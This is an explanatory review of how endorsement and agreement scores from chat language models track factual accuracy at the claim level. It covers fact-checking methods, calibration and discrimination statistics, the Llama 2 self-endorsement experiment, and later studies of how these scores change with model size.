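# Endorsement Scores and Factual Accuracy in Chat Language Models, and the Effect of Model Size

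## What an endorsement score is and how it is checked against the facts

A chat model that writes a short biography of a minor public figure usually mixes true claims with false ones. It may give the right profession and nationality but the wrong birthplace, all in the same tone. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had human annotators check ChatGPT's biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. They found support for 58% of the claims, and the share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Later models tend to do better, though unevenly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found support for 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. A chart from OpenAI shows error rates between 3.7% and 37.7% on the FActScore test for seven models working without web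 browsing, including GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5.

An endorsement score is a number between 0 and 1 based on a model's own judgements of a claim of this kind. If true claims tended to receive high scores and false claims low ones, a reader could pick out the doubtful parts of an answer without looking anything up. Whether researchers find this pattern depends a good deal on how they check the facts and which statistic they report.

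### From an answer to scored claims

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on example answers to instructions, then adjusting it towards the answers people prefer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the usual form of this last step does not focus on factuality.

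The program writes an answer by drawing a token at random according to the computed probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The same question can therefore produce different answers, each called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the program almost always takes the most probable token, and at 1.0 it uses the computed probabilities unchanged. People compare samples in the hope that a detail the model has learned well will keep appearing, while a guess will vary.

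Samples differ in wording and order, so researchers first split them into claims, each a single self-contained factual statement. Whole sentences are too coarse. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported information. A language model normally does the splitting. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, instruct it to list all the facts in an answer without repeats, each as a sentence that stands alone. The sentences must stand alone because nobody can check a claim about "the film" without knowing which film.

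Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators reviewed 451 facts that an automatic fact-checker had extracted from model answers. They judged 12.68% of the facts incomplete, about half of them because a condition had been lost. The extractor found an average of 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24. A claim extracted from a true sentence can be false, and then both the score and the fact-check apply to a claim the model never made.

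Once the claims are on the table, a model can score them in several ways. The agreement score compares answers with one another. A researcher samples several answers to the same question, splits one of them into claims, and has a model decide, for each claim and each other answer, whether that answer supports the claim:

agreement score = number of other samples that support the claim ÷ number of other samples

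With five samples, the divisor is four, so the score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Wang and colleagues introduced the term "endorsement score" for this quantity alone. They have the model treat another answer as the truth and label the claim true, false or inconclusive.

The checker is the model that makes these decisions. It may be the model that wrote the claim, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, or a different one. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to check claims from seven models. On the standard count, an answer that never mentions a claim lowers its score as much as one that contradicts it. The same paper also tries a variant whose divisor includes only the answers that mention the claim. Both counts can be called "agreement", but a claim that one other answer supports and three omit scores 0.25 on the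 standard count and 1.0 on the variant.

P(True) scores an answer without comparing it to others. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the score. The same procedure works for one claim from a long answer, with or without the surrounding passage. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services do not always provide.

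Stated confidence is a number the model writes out, such as "85%" or "7 out of 10", which the researcher rescales to run from 0 to 1. The model generates this number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's underlying probabilities.

### Checking claims against outside sources

All of these scores come from the model itself, so researchers need to check each claim independently of the model to learn whether the scores track the truth. An answer's factual accuracy is the share of its claims that pass this check.

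Min and colleagues' FActScore checks model-written biographies against Wikipedia. It splits each biography into claims, computes the share that Wikipedia supports, and averages that share over all the biographies the model did not decline to write. Human annotation cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version. For each claim, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model, which judges whether the claim is true or false.

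Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for the automated version, but this measures error in the overall accuracy estimate, not in the verdicts on individual claims. Their closest estimate of the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's biographies was 58.7%, against 58.3% from the human annotators, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. The same estimator reached an F1 of only 70.5 out of 100 at identifying unsupported claims. (F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that are flagged.) Any study of endorsement scores has to pair each claim's verdict with that claim's score, and the errors do not cancel out in that comparison.

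FActScore can also count a true claim as unsupported because the Wikipedia page it checks leaves the fact out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's page does not. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about rarely mentioned people, they found that 3 were true.

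SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims against Google Search results instead of the single page FActScore uses. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each so that it stands alone, and discards those irrelevant to the question. It then writes a search query and reads the results, by default five times per claim, before giving a verdict. Checking one answer takes about 28 minutes and costs about 50 cents. On 786 biography claims, SAFE matched the majority verdict of three annotators 84.48% of the time, and FActScore matched it 69.97% of the time. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FActScore, because the annotators could use the whole internet rather than one page. Zhao and colleagues were also testing their own method, which tries Wikipedia before Google and matched the annotators 89.31% of the time.

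Newer checkers still have this problem. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a web-search method that extracts only claims it considers verifiable, on 300 claims. It matched the consensus of two annotators on 84% of them, while the annotators agreed with each other on 78%. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the claims it rejected were ones the annotators considered supported. A faster related method mostly errs in the other direction. *VeriFastScore* (2025) estimates its own verification error at 8.5%, and 76% of those errors were wrong acceptances.

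The choice of source can matter more than any of this. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims by web search, then checked the same claims against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that write long answers, measured accuracy was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia. Two studies may therefore report different "factual accuracy" for the same model because they used different sources.

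### Discrimination and calibration

Once every claim has a score and a verdict, we can measure the score's discrimination and calibration. A score can easily do well on one and poorly on the other. Discrimination is how well the score ranks true claims above false ones. Calibration is how closely the score matches the share of claims given that score that are true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

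Suppose 60% of the claims in an answer are true. A model that scores every claim 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because true and false claims get the same score. If it instead scored each true claim 0.2 and each false claim 0.1, it would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated. A reader looking for the least reliable sentence in a biography needs discrimination, and one deciding whether a score of 85% is high enough to act on also needs calibration.

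Four statistics recur in the literature.

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise together along a straight line. Here one quantity is the score and the other is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. It measures discrimination only.
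- Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts claims into groups with similar scores. In each group it takes the gap between the average score and the share of true claims, then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of claims. Zero is perfect.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It responds to discrimination and calibration together. A constant score of 0.5 earns 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues treat as chance level.

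Researchers choose how to group predictions when they calculate ECE. Guo and colleagues divide the scale into intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. This choice can change the result considerably.

### Ten invented claims

Suppose a model writes five biographies of the same little-known violinist. A researcher splits one of them into ten claims. For each claim, the researcher counts how many of the other four biographies support it and checks whether the claim is true. Six of the ten claims are true.

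| Agreement score | True claims | False claims | Share true | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

AUROC compares every true claim with every false one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The true claim has the higher score in 17 pairs, the two tie in 4, and the false claim has the higher score in 3. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (17 + 2)/24, or about 0.79. Without the half-credit, it would be 17/24, or about 0.71. Ties are common with agreement scores because so few values are possible.

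To calculate ECE, we treat each distinct score as a group and weight its gap by its share of the ten claims, which gives 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.175. If we instead merge the claims into two groups, those scoring 0.5 or less and those scoring more, the gaps inside each group partly offset each other and ECE drops to 0.075, even though the scores and verdicts are the same.

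The Brier score is 0.169. The correlation between endorsement score and truth is 0.58 across the ten claims, but 0.88 across the five rows of the table, where each score is compared with its share of true claims. Averaging removes the variation within each row, so a chart of averages can make a moderate correlation look strong.

Most of the error in both measures comes from one false claim that has a perfect score. Suppose all five biographies give Vienna as the violinist's birthplace, but she was born in Graz. A model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, and the agreement score cannot detect it. Without this claim, AUROC would be 0.97. The claim also accounts for well over half of the Brier score. Raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 1.0 does not help, because it removes two true claims and keeps the false one. Five of the six claims that score at least 0.75 are true (83%), compared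 with three of the four that score 1.0 (75%).

### When accuracy and checking errors move the numbers

Larger models usually get more facts right, and that alone can lower their ECE. For a model that gives every claim a score of 1.0, ECE is 0.40 if 60% of its claims are true and 0.05 if 95% are true. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases because the scores don't distinguish true claims from false ones. A lower ECE is therefore weak evidence by itself that larger models score their claims better.

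Errors in the fact-check tend to pull AUROC the other way. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what happens when the checking errors are unrelated to the score. Let p be the share of accepted claims that really are true and q the share of rejected claims that really are false. Their result then simplifies to:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (actual AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

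With VeriScore's audited figures, p = 0.97 and q = 0.65, the multiplier is 0.62. An actual AUROC of 0.79 would be measured as 0.68, and even a perfect endorsement score would have a measured AUROC of no more than 0.81.

Santilli and colleagues note that, with enough data, errors of this sort should not change how competing scores rank on the same dataset. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the shares of accepted and rejected claims that are mislabelled depend on how many of a model's claims are true. Suppose a fact-checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones, and two models both have an actual AUROC of 0.79. The measured AUROC is 0.73 for a model with 60% of its claims true, but only 0.63 for a model with 95% true, because more than half of the claims rejected for the second model are true.

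The formula fails if the fact-checker and the score make the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues show that the measured AUROC can then be too high, and they see a particular risk when one language model serves in both roles. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography called Samuel Oboh Nigerian, while Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. A method that uses the model's other samples accepted the claim, and so did a checker given Wikipedia passages, apparently because both associated the name with the nationality. A study that used this method for its score and this checker to verify claims would record the false claim as true, with a high score, and count it as a success.

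## The Llama 2 experiment on two sizes of chat model

The term "endorsement score" comes from a method for improving a model's answers without using outside sources. Wang and colleagues first described the method in a February 2024 preprint. In August 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues published a version titled *Improving LLM Generations via Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement*, which adds biography results for a third model and a fuller discussion of limits. The main experiments use two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 70 billion (70B). Comparing models from the same family is a cleaner test of the effect of size than comparing models from different companies.

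Researchers were already comparing a model's samples to detect errors. Wang and colleagues wanted to use such comparisons to produce a better answer, and they saw weaknesses in two existing methods. Universal self-consistency shows a model all its sampled answers at once and asks it to pick the most consistent one, but it can't combine the good parts of several answers. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. Wang and colleagues thought this kind of self-correction needs a strong model. Comparing one statement with one short text is much easier, so they expected it to work for small models too.

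### From ten answers to one

For a biography, the method prompts the model with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. The model generates ten answers at temperature 1.0, using nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens. The same model then splits each answer into claims.

Next, the model treats each of the other nine answers in turn as true and labels the claim true, false or inconclusive. The agreement score is the number of "true" verdicts divided by nine, so an answer that doesn't address the claim counts the same as one that contradicts it. To score well, a claim must recur often across the answers as well as be consistent with them.

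The preprint gives an example in which the 70B model checked claims about a quiz question on the colour of a Russian Blue cat. One claim called the breed popular and known for its intelligence. The model chose "inconclusive" on the grounds that the other answer covered only the cat's coat and looks. It marked a claim about a silver-grey coat false because the other answer had blue-grey. Another claim said the colour ranges from light blue-grey to dark charcoal, with a possible silver or black sheen. For this claim, the model had three facts: the breed has a blue-grey coat, the exact colour varies between individuals, and the cats are known for their intelligence. None of these mentions charcoal or a sheen, but the model answered "true". Even the larger model could therefore endorse a claim that the text it was given did not support.

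The model saw only three claims because of a shortcut that Wang and colleagues call context pruning. The model receives only the few claims from the other answer that share the most words with the claim being tested, rather than the whole answer. Keeping five claims halves the computation. Pruning reduced factual accuracy more for the smaller model. With the 7B model, the final biographies were 67.7% accurate when it checked against full answers, 65.7% when it saw three claims and 62.5% when it saw one. With the 70B model, the figures were 73.1%, 73.0% and 72.4%.

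The last step produces the final answer in one of two ways. Selection averages the claim scores within each of the ten answers and returns the answer with the highest average. Regeneration pools the claims from all ten, drops those with low scores, and has the model write a new answer. Because the pool is repetitive, an algorithm called K-means first groups claims that use similar words. The number of groups equals the average number of claims per answer, and only the claim nearest the centre of each group is kept. The model then receives these claims as "knowledge from other sources", along with the original question. The prompt doesn't forbid new claims, so a regenerated biography can contain some that were never scored.

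### Do higher scores go with true claims?

To test whether the scores corresponded to factual accuracy, Wang and colleagues used the 183 people from FActScore. As in FActScore's automated version, a separate model checked each claim against retrieved passages. The model was an earlier 7B Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the passages came from an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

Wang and colleagues report a clear positive relationship between agreement score and factual accuracy in both Llama 2 models. The relationship was stronger for the 70B model. The 7B model tended to give high scores to certain false claims.

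The whole correlation result takes up one paragraph and a figure. The text gives no coefficient for either model and no test of the difference between them, so readers can't tell whether the gap is large or could be due to chance. A positive correlation also doesn't establish good calibration. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* later found expected calibration errors of around 10% with the same kind of score.

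Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger correlation to the 70B model's "stronger ability", but they did not test this explanation, and the phrase could refer to at least two abilities. The 70B model may have learned more about the people, so that its true claims recur while its guesses vary. It may also be a better checker, less likely to answer "true" when another answer doesn't mention the claim. Having the 70B model check the 7B model's claims would help to separate the two. If the correlation rose to the 70B level, the 7B model's weakness would be its checking. If the correlation stayed low, the cause would more likely be the 7B model's knowledge and how consistently it repeats its mistakes.

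The same question applies to the 7B model's highly scored errors. A false claim scores 1.0 only if all nine verdicts are "true", which occasional random mistakes would seldom produce. Either the other answers contained the same error, or something about the claim led the model to accept it repeatedly.

The two models also scored different claims because each wrote its own biographies, averaging 16.8 claims for the 7B model and 20.0 for the 70B model. If one model kept more to well-known facts, or tended to get details wrong in a different way each time, its scores would look better even if it checked claims no better than the other. The difference in overall accuracy is a less likely explanation. Accuracy was 53.2% for the 7B model and 63.1% for the 70B model, and a shift of that size near the middle of the scale has little effect on a correlation.

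The judge is another source of doubt. Wang and colleagues justify using such a small model by citing Min and colleagues, who found that it agreed closely with ChatGPT as a judge. That agreement was on average accuracy, with the two judges ranking 13 sets of biographies in almost the same order. The small model was much worse than ChatGPT at finding individual unsupported claims. When both judges worked from retrieved passages, the small model had an F1 of 61.9 at this task on ChatGPT's biographies, compared with 80.2 for ChatGPT. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 58.3.

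With retrieved passages alone, the small judge was also too lenient, rating ChatGPT's biographies 75.4% accurate, about 17 points above the human annotators' figure. Min and colleagues corrected most of this error by adding a second test, which estimates how probable each word of a claim is given the text of Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues describe the retrieval step but don't mention the second test. Their accuracy figures may therefore be too high, and they aren't comparable with the human figure for ChatGPT.

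It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison between sizes. Random mistakes by the judge would weaken the correlation, while mistakes it shares with the model could inflate it. Some shared mistakes are likely because all three models come from the Llama line, but they may not be equally common at both sizes. Human verdicts on a few hundred claims from each model would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Later claim-level studies differ on the effect of model size. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, measured a lower AUROC on biographies for GPT-4o (0.72) than for the less capable GPT-4o mini (0.77).

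### The model with the weaker correlation gained most

Most of the paper is about whether the method makes answers more accurate. On the same biographies, it improved accuracy for both Llama 2 models and for Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral uses only part of its parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious how to rank it by size against the Llama 2 models.

| Model | Accuracy of a single answer | After selection | After regeneration | Claims per biography, single and regenerated | Reduction in error rate |
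|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 16.8 and 14.9 | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.1% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 20.0 and 18.3 | 27% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76.3% | 79.3% | 84.1% | 18.2 and 17.3 | 33% |

The rival methods improved accuracy much less. Universal self-consistency changed it by no more than 1.5 points in either direction. Chain-of-verification raised the 7B model's accuracy to 54.8%, but cut its biographies from 16.8 claims to 9.8. It also lowered Mixtral's accuracy to 67.2%. Asking the 70B model to revise its own answer raised its accuracy to 64.9%, a small but statistically significant gain.

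Regeneration added 14.5 percentage points for the 7B model, 10.0 for the 70B model and 7.8 for Mixtral. The 7B model's larger gain seems odd at first, because the method relies on the scores to pick out true claims and the 7B model's scores had the weaker correlation with the facts.

Much of the 7B model's larger gain came from having more errors to remove. Almost half of its claims were wrong to begin with, compared with about a quarter of Mixtral's. The last column divides each gain by the model's initial error rate. On this measure, the three results are close, with Mixtral slightly ahead. A gain in percentage points is therefore not a reliable measure of which model scores its claims best.

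Regeneration also requires little of the scores. Ten biographies from the 7B model contain about 168 claims, and the method needs only about 17. It can discard many true claims as long as the few it keeps are better than average. A correlation describes the whole range of scores, but regeneration uses only the highest, so the final biography would be no worse if the scores were of little use for telling a middling claim from a poor one.

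Shorter answers explain only a little of the improvement. Multiplying the number of claims by the accuracy gives roughly 8.9 true claims in an ordinary biography from the 7B model and 10.1 in a regenerated one, while false claims fall from about 7.9 to 4.8. The regenerated biography gains true details that were scattered over ten drafts. Selection can't do this, because even the best of the ten drafts has mistakes. Selection's gains were between 3.0 and 5.0 points.

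The lenient judge may have inflated these results as well. Regeneration favours claims that appear in every sample, including any false associations that the judge shares. The size of this effect is unknown. It could account for part of the gain, though probably not for a third of all errors.

### What the threshold shows about the two models

Regeneration uses a threshold to decide which claims count as well supported. Wang and colleagues set it at 1.0 for the 7B model and 0.8 for the 70B model. They chose these values empirically and do not mention using a separate set of people to do so, so the gains may be slightly overstated. Each claim is checked against nine other answers, so a threshold of 0.8 requires support from at least eight of them.

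As Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 1.0, accuracy kept improving for the 7B model but rose and then fell for the 70B model. They suggest that a very high threshold leaves the 70B model with too few claims, and too little variety among them. At 1.0, an average of 11.3 claims remained for the 70B model, compared with 16.7 for the 7B model. A model that usually writes 20 claims but is given only 11 will presumably add others from memory that the method has not checked.

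The paper's written rule, which discards every claim whose score does not exceed the threshold, doesn't fit these numbers. No score can exceed 1.0, so a threshold of 1.0 would discard every claim. The researchers must have kept claims that scored exactly 1.0. The wording makes no difference at 0.8, because no claim can score exactly 0.8 with nine checks.

It is still striking that the less accurate model had more claims with full support. If full support reliably indicated truth, we would expect the 70B model to have more of them, since it makes more claims and a larger share of them are correct. Most likely, too many of the 7B model's claims receive perfect scores, which would fit the high-scoring wrong claims in the correlation result. Its samples might also be more alike.

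However, the clustering step makes the two numbers hard to compare. It selects at most one claim per group, and the number of groups is the average number of claims per answer, which is about 17 for the 7B model and 20 for the 70B model. With 16.7 claims selected, the 7B model was practically at its limit, so it could have had 20 fully supported claims or 100. The 70B model was far below its limit, so its 11.3 is closer to a real count.

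Both figures can count the same fact more than once. If all ten biographies say that a woman was born in Lagos, they yield ten claims that can all score 1.0. K-means compares words, not meanings, so "She was born in Lagos" and "Her birthplace is Lagos, Nigeria" may land in separate groups and both be selected. Claims with identical wording will probably fall into one group. A model that phrases its facts the same way every time could therefore end up with fewer selected claims than one that varies its wording, even if both support the same facts. The paper doesn't report how many claims scored 1.0 before clustering or how many of those were true, and both numbers would be needed to tell which model gives perfect scores more readily.

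The number of samples also mattered less for the 70B model. With two samples, each claim is checked against only one other answer, so it scores either 0 or 1. This still raised the 70B model's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.4%, most of the gain it made with ten samples. When Wang and colleagues took claims from two answers but scored them against all ten, accuracy was 71.3%. The extra checks therefore added about a percentage point, and most of the remaining gain came from having more claims to choose from.

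The 7B model improved more steadily as samples were added, possibly because its individual verdicts are noisier and a reliable score takes more of them. Wang and colleagues expect it would improve further with more than ten samples. But its threshold was 1.0, so each added sample also made the test stricter. With two samples, a claim needs support from the one other sample, and with ten, it needs support from all nine others. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more evidence from the benefit of a stricter test.

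### Trivia, arithmetic and an outside test

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. They let the models explain their answers, so each answer contained around five claims. Regeneration raised the accuracy of these claims from 57.4% to 65.0% for the 7B model, from 65.1% to 71.7% for the 70B model, and from 65.5% to 68.3% for Mixtral. Errors fell by nearly a fifth for the Llama models and by less than a tenth for Mixtral, much less than on biographies.

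The share of responses that contained the correct answer rose only slightly, from 70.0% to 70.7% for the 7B model and from 84.1% to 85.3% for the 70B model. The method improved the surrounding explanation much more than the answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models already being more accurate on the exact answer than on the other facts they mentioned.

They also tried selection on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, using only Mixtral and treating each sentence as a claim. Mixtral solved 80.8% of the problems this way, up from 68.4% with a single answer. The answers are numbers, so a program can also count them and take the most common one without checking any claims. That method solved 80.3%, so scoring each step separately added almost nothing here.

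An independent group, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), has since compared selection and regeneration with its own method in *Integrative Decoding*. It tested six chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the Llama 2 7B model that Wang and colleagues had used. The task was to list five major achievements of a computer scientist, and GPT-4 judged each item using information from Wikipedia.

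The Llama 2 model's accuracy barely changed on this task. It was 16.2% for ordinary answers, 15.0% after selection and 16.4% after regeneration. Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 37.2% to 47.3% with selection and 50.5% with regeneration. Llama 3 8B rose from 26.6% to 34.5% with regeneration, while GLM-4 9B lost about one point with either method.

Llama 2 7B had the most errors of the six models but gained almost nothing, so a model's gain is not always proportional to its errors. The method must replace errors with true claims as well as remove them, and it can find true claims only if the model produces them repeatedly. A model that gets one achievement in six right may produce few such claims. Llama 2 7B produced many on general biographies, where more than half of its claims passed the check.

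Other differences between the two experiments may also matter. Cheng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for every model, while Wang and colleagues used 1.0 for Llama 2 7B. A list of five achievements also has less room than a biography for easy facts that tend to recur, such as nationality and profession. Cheng and colleagues also used a far stronger model as the judge. Showing how much each difference contributed would require rerunning the original 183 biographies with the stronger judge.

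Cheng and colleagues found that regeneration had a drawback for very long answers too. On a test requiring detailed descriptions of an object, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3's claims from 90.0% to 91.8%. But the model's score for the number of true facts provided, measured against a target of 128, fell from 70.7% to 47.7%.

### How far two models can take the question

The larger model's scores matched the facts better, but the comparison covers only two models from one family, which is too few to establish a trend. Wang and colleagues report no correlation for Mixtral. All the scores compared come from biographies, and from models several generations older than those in use now. The result is a reasonable basis for a starting hypothesis about size, but weak evidence for a general effect.

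In each run, a single model wrote the answers, split them into claims, checked the claims and wrote the final version. Wang and colleagues chose this design to show what a model can do without help. Changing the model's size therefore changes every stage at once. A larger model may, for instance, split sentences more cleanly. In the Russian Blue example, one "fact" covered the breed, the thickness of the coat and its colour, so three statements received a single verdict. If the 7B model bundled facts like this more often, its scores would be lower even if its knowledge and checking were as good as the larger model's.

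Wang and colleagues name models' sensitivity to prompt wording as another weakness. They used one checking question throughout, and a different wording might suit one model size better than the other.

They regard the amount of computation as the main limitation. One biography from the 7B model requires about 1,500 checking questions, because there are ten answers with an average of 16.8 claims each, and each claim is checked nine times. One from the 70B model requires 1,800. The number of pairs of answers to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of samples. Cheng and colleagues timed the method on Llama 3 8B with only four samples, and found that each token of the final answer took 82 times as long as in ordinary generation when the method used selection, and 71 times as long when it used regeneration. The 7B model's regenerated biographies were more accurate than the 70B model's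 ordinary ones (67.7% against 63.1%), but the extra computation removes much of the smaller model's speed advantage.

In the published paper, Wang and colleagues caution that a claim can have a high score and still be wrong if the model's knowledge is outdated or if it learned from unreliable text. If a football manager changed clubs after the model's training data ended, all ten biographies may name the old club, and each will support the others. More computation would not prevent such errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can't avoid them without outside information.

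## Studies of single claims in long answers

Wang and colleagues left open whether the 70B Llama 2 model's scores matched the facts better because of how it wrote the answers or how it checked them. Later studies cover more models and report AUROC and calibration error at the level of single claims. In most of their comparisons, the AUROC of agreement scores does not improve as models become larger or more capable, and in many it declines.

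### Agreement scores in three model families

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* has the broadest size comparison. It covers seven chat models: Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and Qwen2 at 7B, 57B and 72B. The prompts came from three collections: requests for biographies of 500 people, LongFact with 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu with 7,917 entities from real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The researchers reviewed 30 samples of GPT-4o's work by hand and found an error rate of 6.4%.

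The study compared five scores. The agreement score and a variant that ignores samples that never mention the claim both use 20 extra samples per question. Two others are forms of P(True), one with the topic in the prompt and one without. The fifth is a stated confidence from 0 to 10. To compute the agreement score for all seven models, Llama 3 8B answered yes or no to whether each sample supported the claim. Its prompt told it to go by the sample and not by its own knowledge.

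For the smallest model in each family, the agreement score had the highest AUROC of the five in eight of nine comparisons. The variant did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.64 on Llama 3 8B's biographies, against 0.83 for the standard count. This is probably because other samples usually omit an invented detail rather than contradict it, and the variant ignores omissions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also supports using agreement between answers, though for whole answers to scientific questions, where it was better calibrated than P(True) or stated confidence.

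The researchers tested the effect of model size on two of the five scores. The table gives the AUROC for the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Test | Family | Agreement score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.831 and 0.825 | 0.711 and 0.732 |
| Biographies | Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0.819 and 0.798 | 0.650 and 0.708 |
| Biographies | Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 0.838 and 0.834 | 0.642 and 0.716 |
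| LongFact | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.773 and 0.737 | 0.669 and 0.742 |
| LongFact | Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0.801 and 0.763 | 0.679 and 0.726 |
| LongFact | Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 0.819 and 0.766 | 0.626 and 0.771 |
| WildHallu | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.820 and 0.783 | 0.798 and 0.812 |
| WildHallu | Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 0.813 and 0.778 | 0.681 and 0.729 |
| WildHallu | Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 0.825 and 0.777 | 0.704 and 0.792 |

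The agreement score's AUROC is lower for the larger model in every row. On biographies, the drops for Llama 3 and Qwen2 are small enough to be noise. On LongFact and WildHallu, the drops are between 0.035 and 0.053. Each model family appears three times, so the nine rows are not independent tests, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, the table gives no evidence that the agreement score works better for larger models.

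The ECE of the agreement score changed little with model size. On biographies, it was 0.100 for both Llama 3 models. The Brier score improved with size in all nine comparisons, probably because larger models got more claims right, not because their scores were better at ranking true claims above false ones. Accuracy affects the Brier score even when calibration is perfect. If every claim gets the same, perfectly calibrated score, the Brier score is 0.24 when 60% of the claims are true and 0.09 when 90% are.

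Errors in the fact-check could account for some of the drop in AUROC. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and two models both have an actual AUROC of 0.85. By the formula from Santilli and colleagues, the measured AUROC would be 0.77 if 85% of a model's claims were true and 0.72 if 92% were. If the two models instead had 50% and 65% of their claims true, their measured values would differ by less than 0.01.

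This fits the biographies, where the small models got only 40% to 50% of claims right and AUROC barely changed. It also fits LongFact, where the low Brier scores imply that most claims were true. It fits WildHallu less well, because the small models got only 63% to 70% of claims right there and AUROC still fell. The paper doesn't report the larger models' accuracy, so this remains a conjecture. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes a claim-level audit of biographies and warns that incomplete or disputed reference answers can seriously distort calibration estimates.

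### Stated confidence improved with size

Stated confidence, by contrast, generally improved with model size. Its AUROC was higher for the larger model in all nine rows, and its ECE on biographies fell from 0.268 to 0.106 for Llama 3, from 0.445 to 0.153 for the Mistral pair, and from 0.415 to 0.114 for Qwen2. ECE rose only on LongFact, from 0.035 to 0.042 for Llama 3 and from 0.035 to 0.061 for Qwen2. In the 70B and 72B models, stated confidence overtook the agreement score on LongFact and WildHallu but remained far behind it on biographies.

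The researchers suggest that this kind of score depends on a model's ability to judge its own output, and that larger models are usually better at this. But the difference between the two columns could also come from which model did the judging. Llama 3 8B made every judgement behind the agreement scores, even when a larger model wrote the claims. For stated confidence, each model rated its own claims, so the judge was larger whenever the writer was. The researchers also describe the improvement as a general property of self-judgement, but they give no P(True) results for the larger models.

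Agreement and stated confidence appear to detect different errors. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, a weighted combination of the two scores had an AUROC of 0.852 and an ECE of 0.041, both better than for either score alone. On WildHallu, the combination raised AUROC to 0.883, from 0.820 for agreement and 0.798 for stated confidence. The researchers chose the weights on separate data. Combining two scores of the same kind helped little or not at all.

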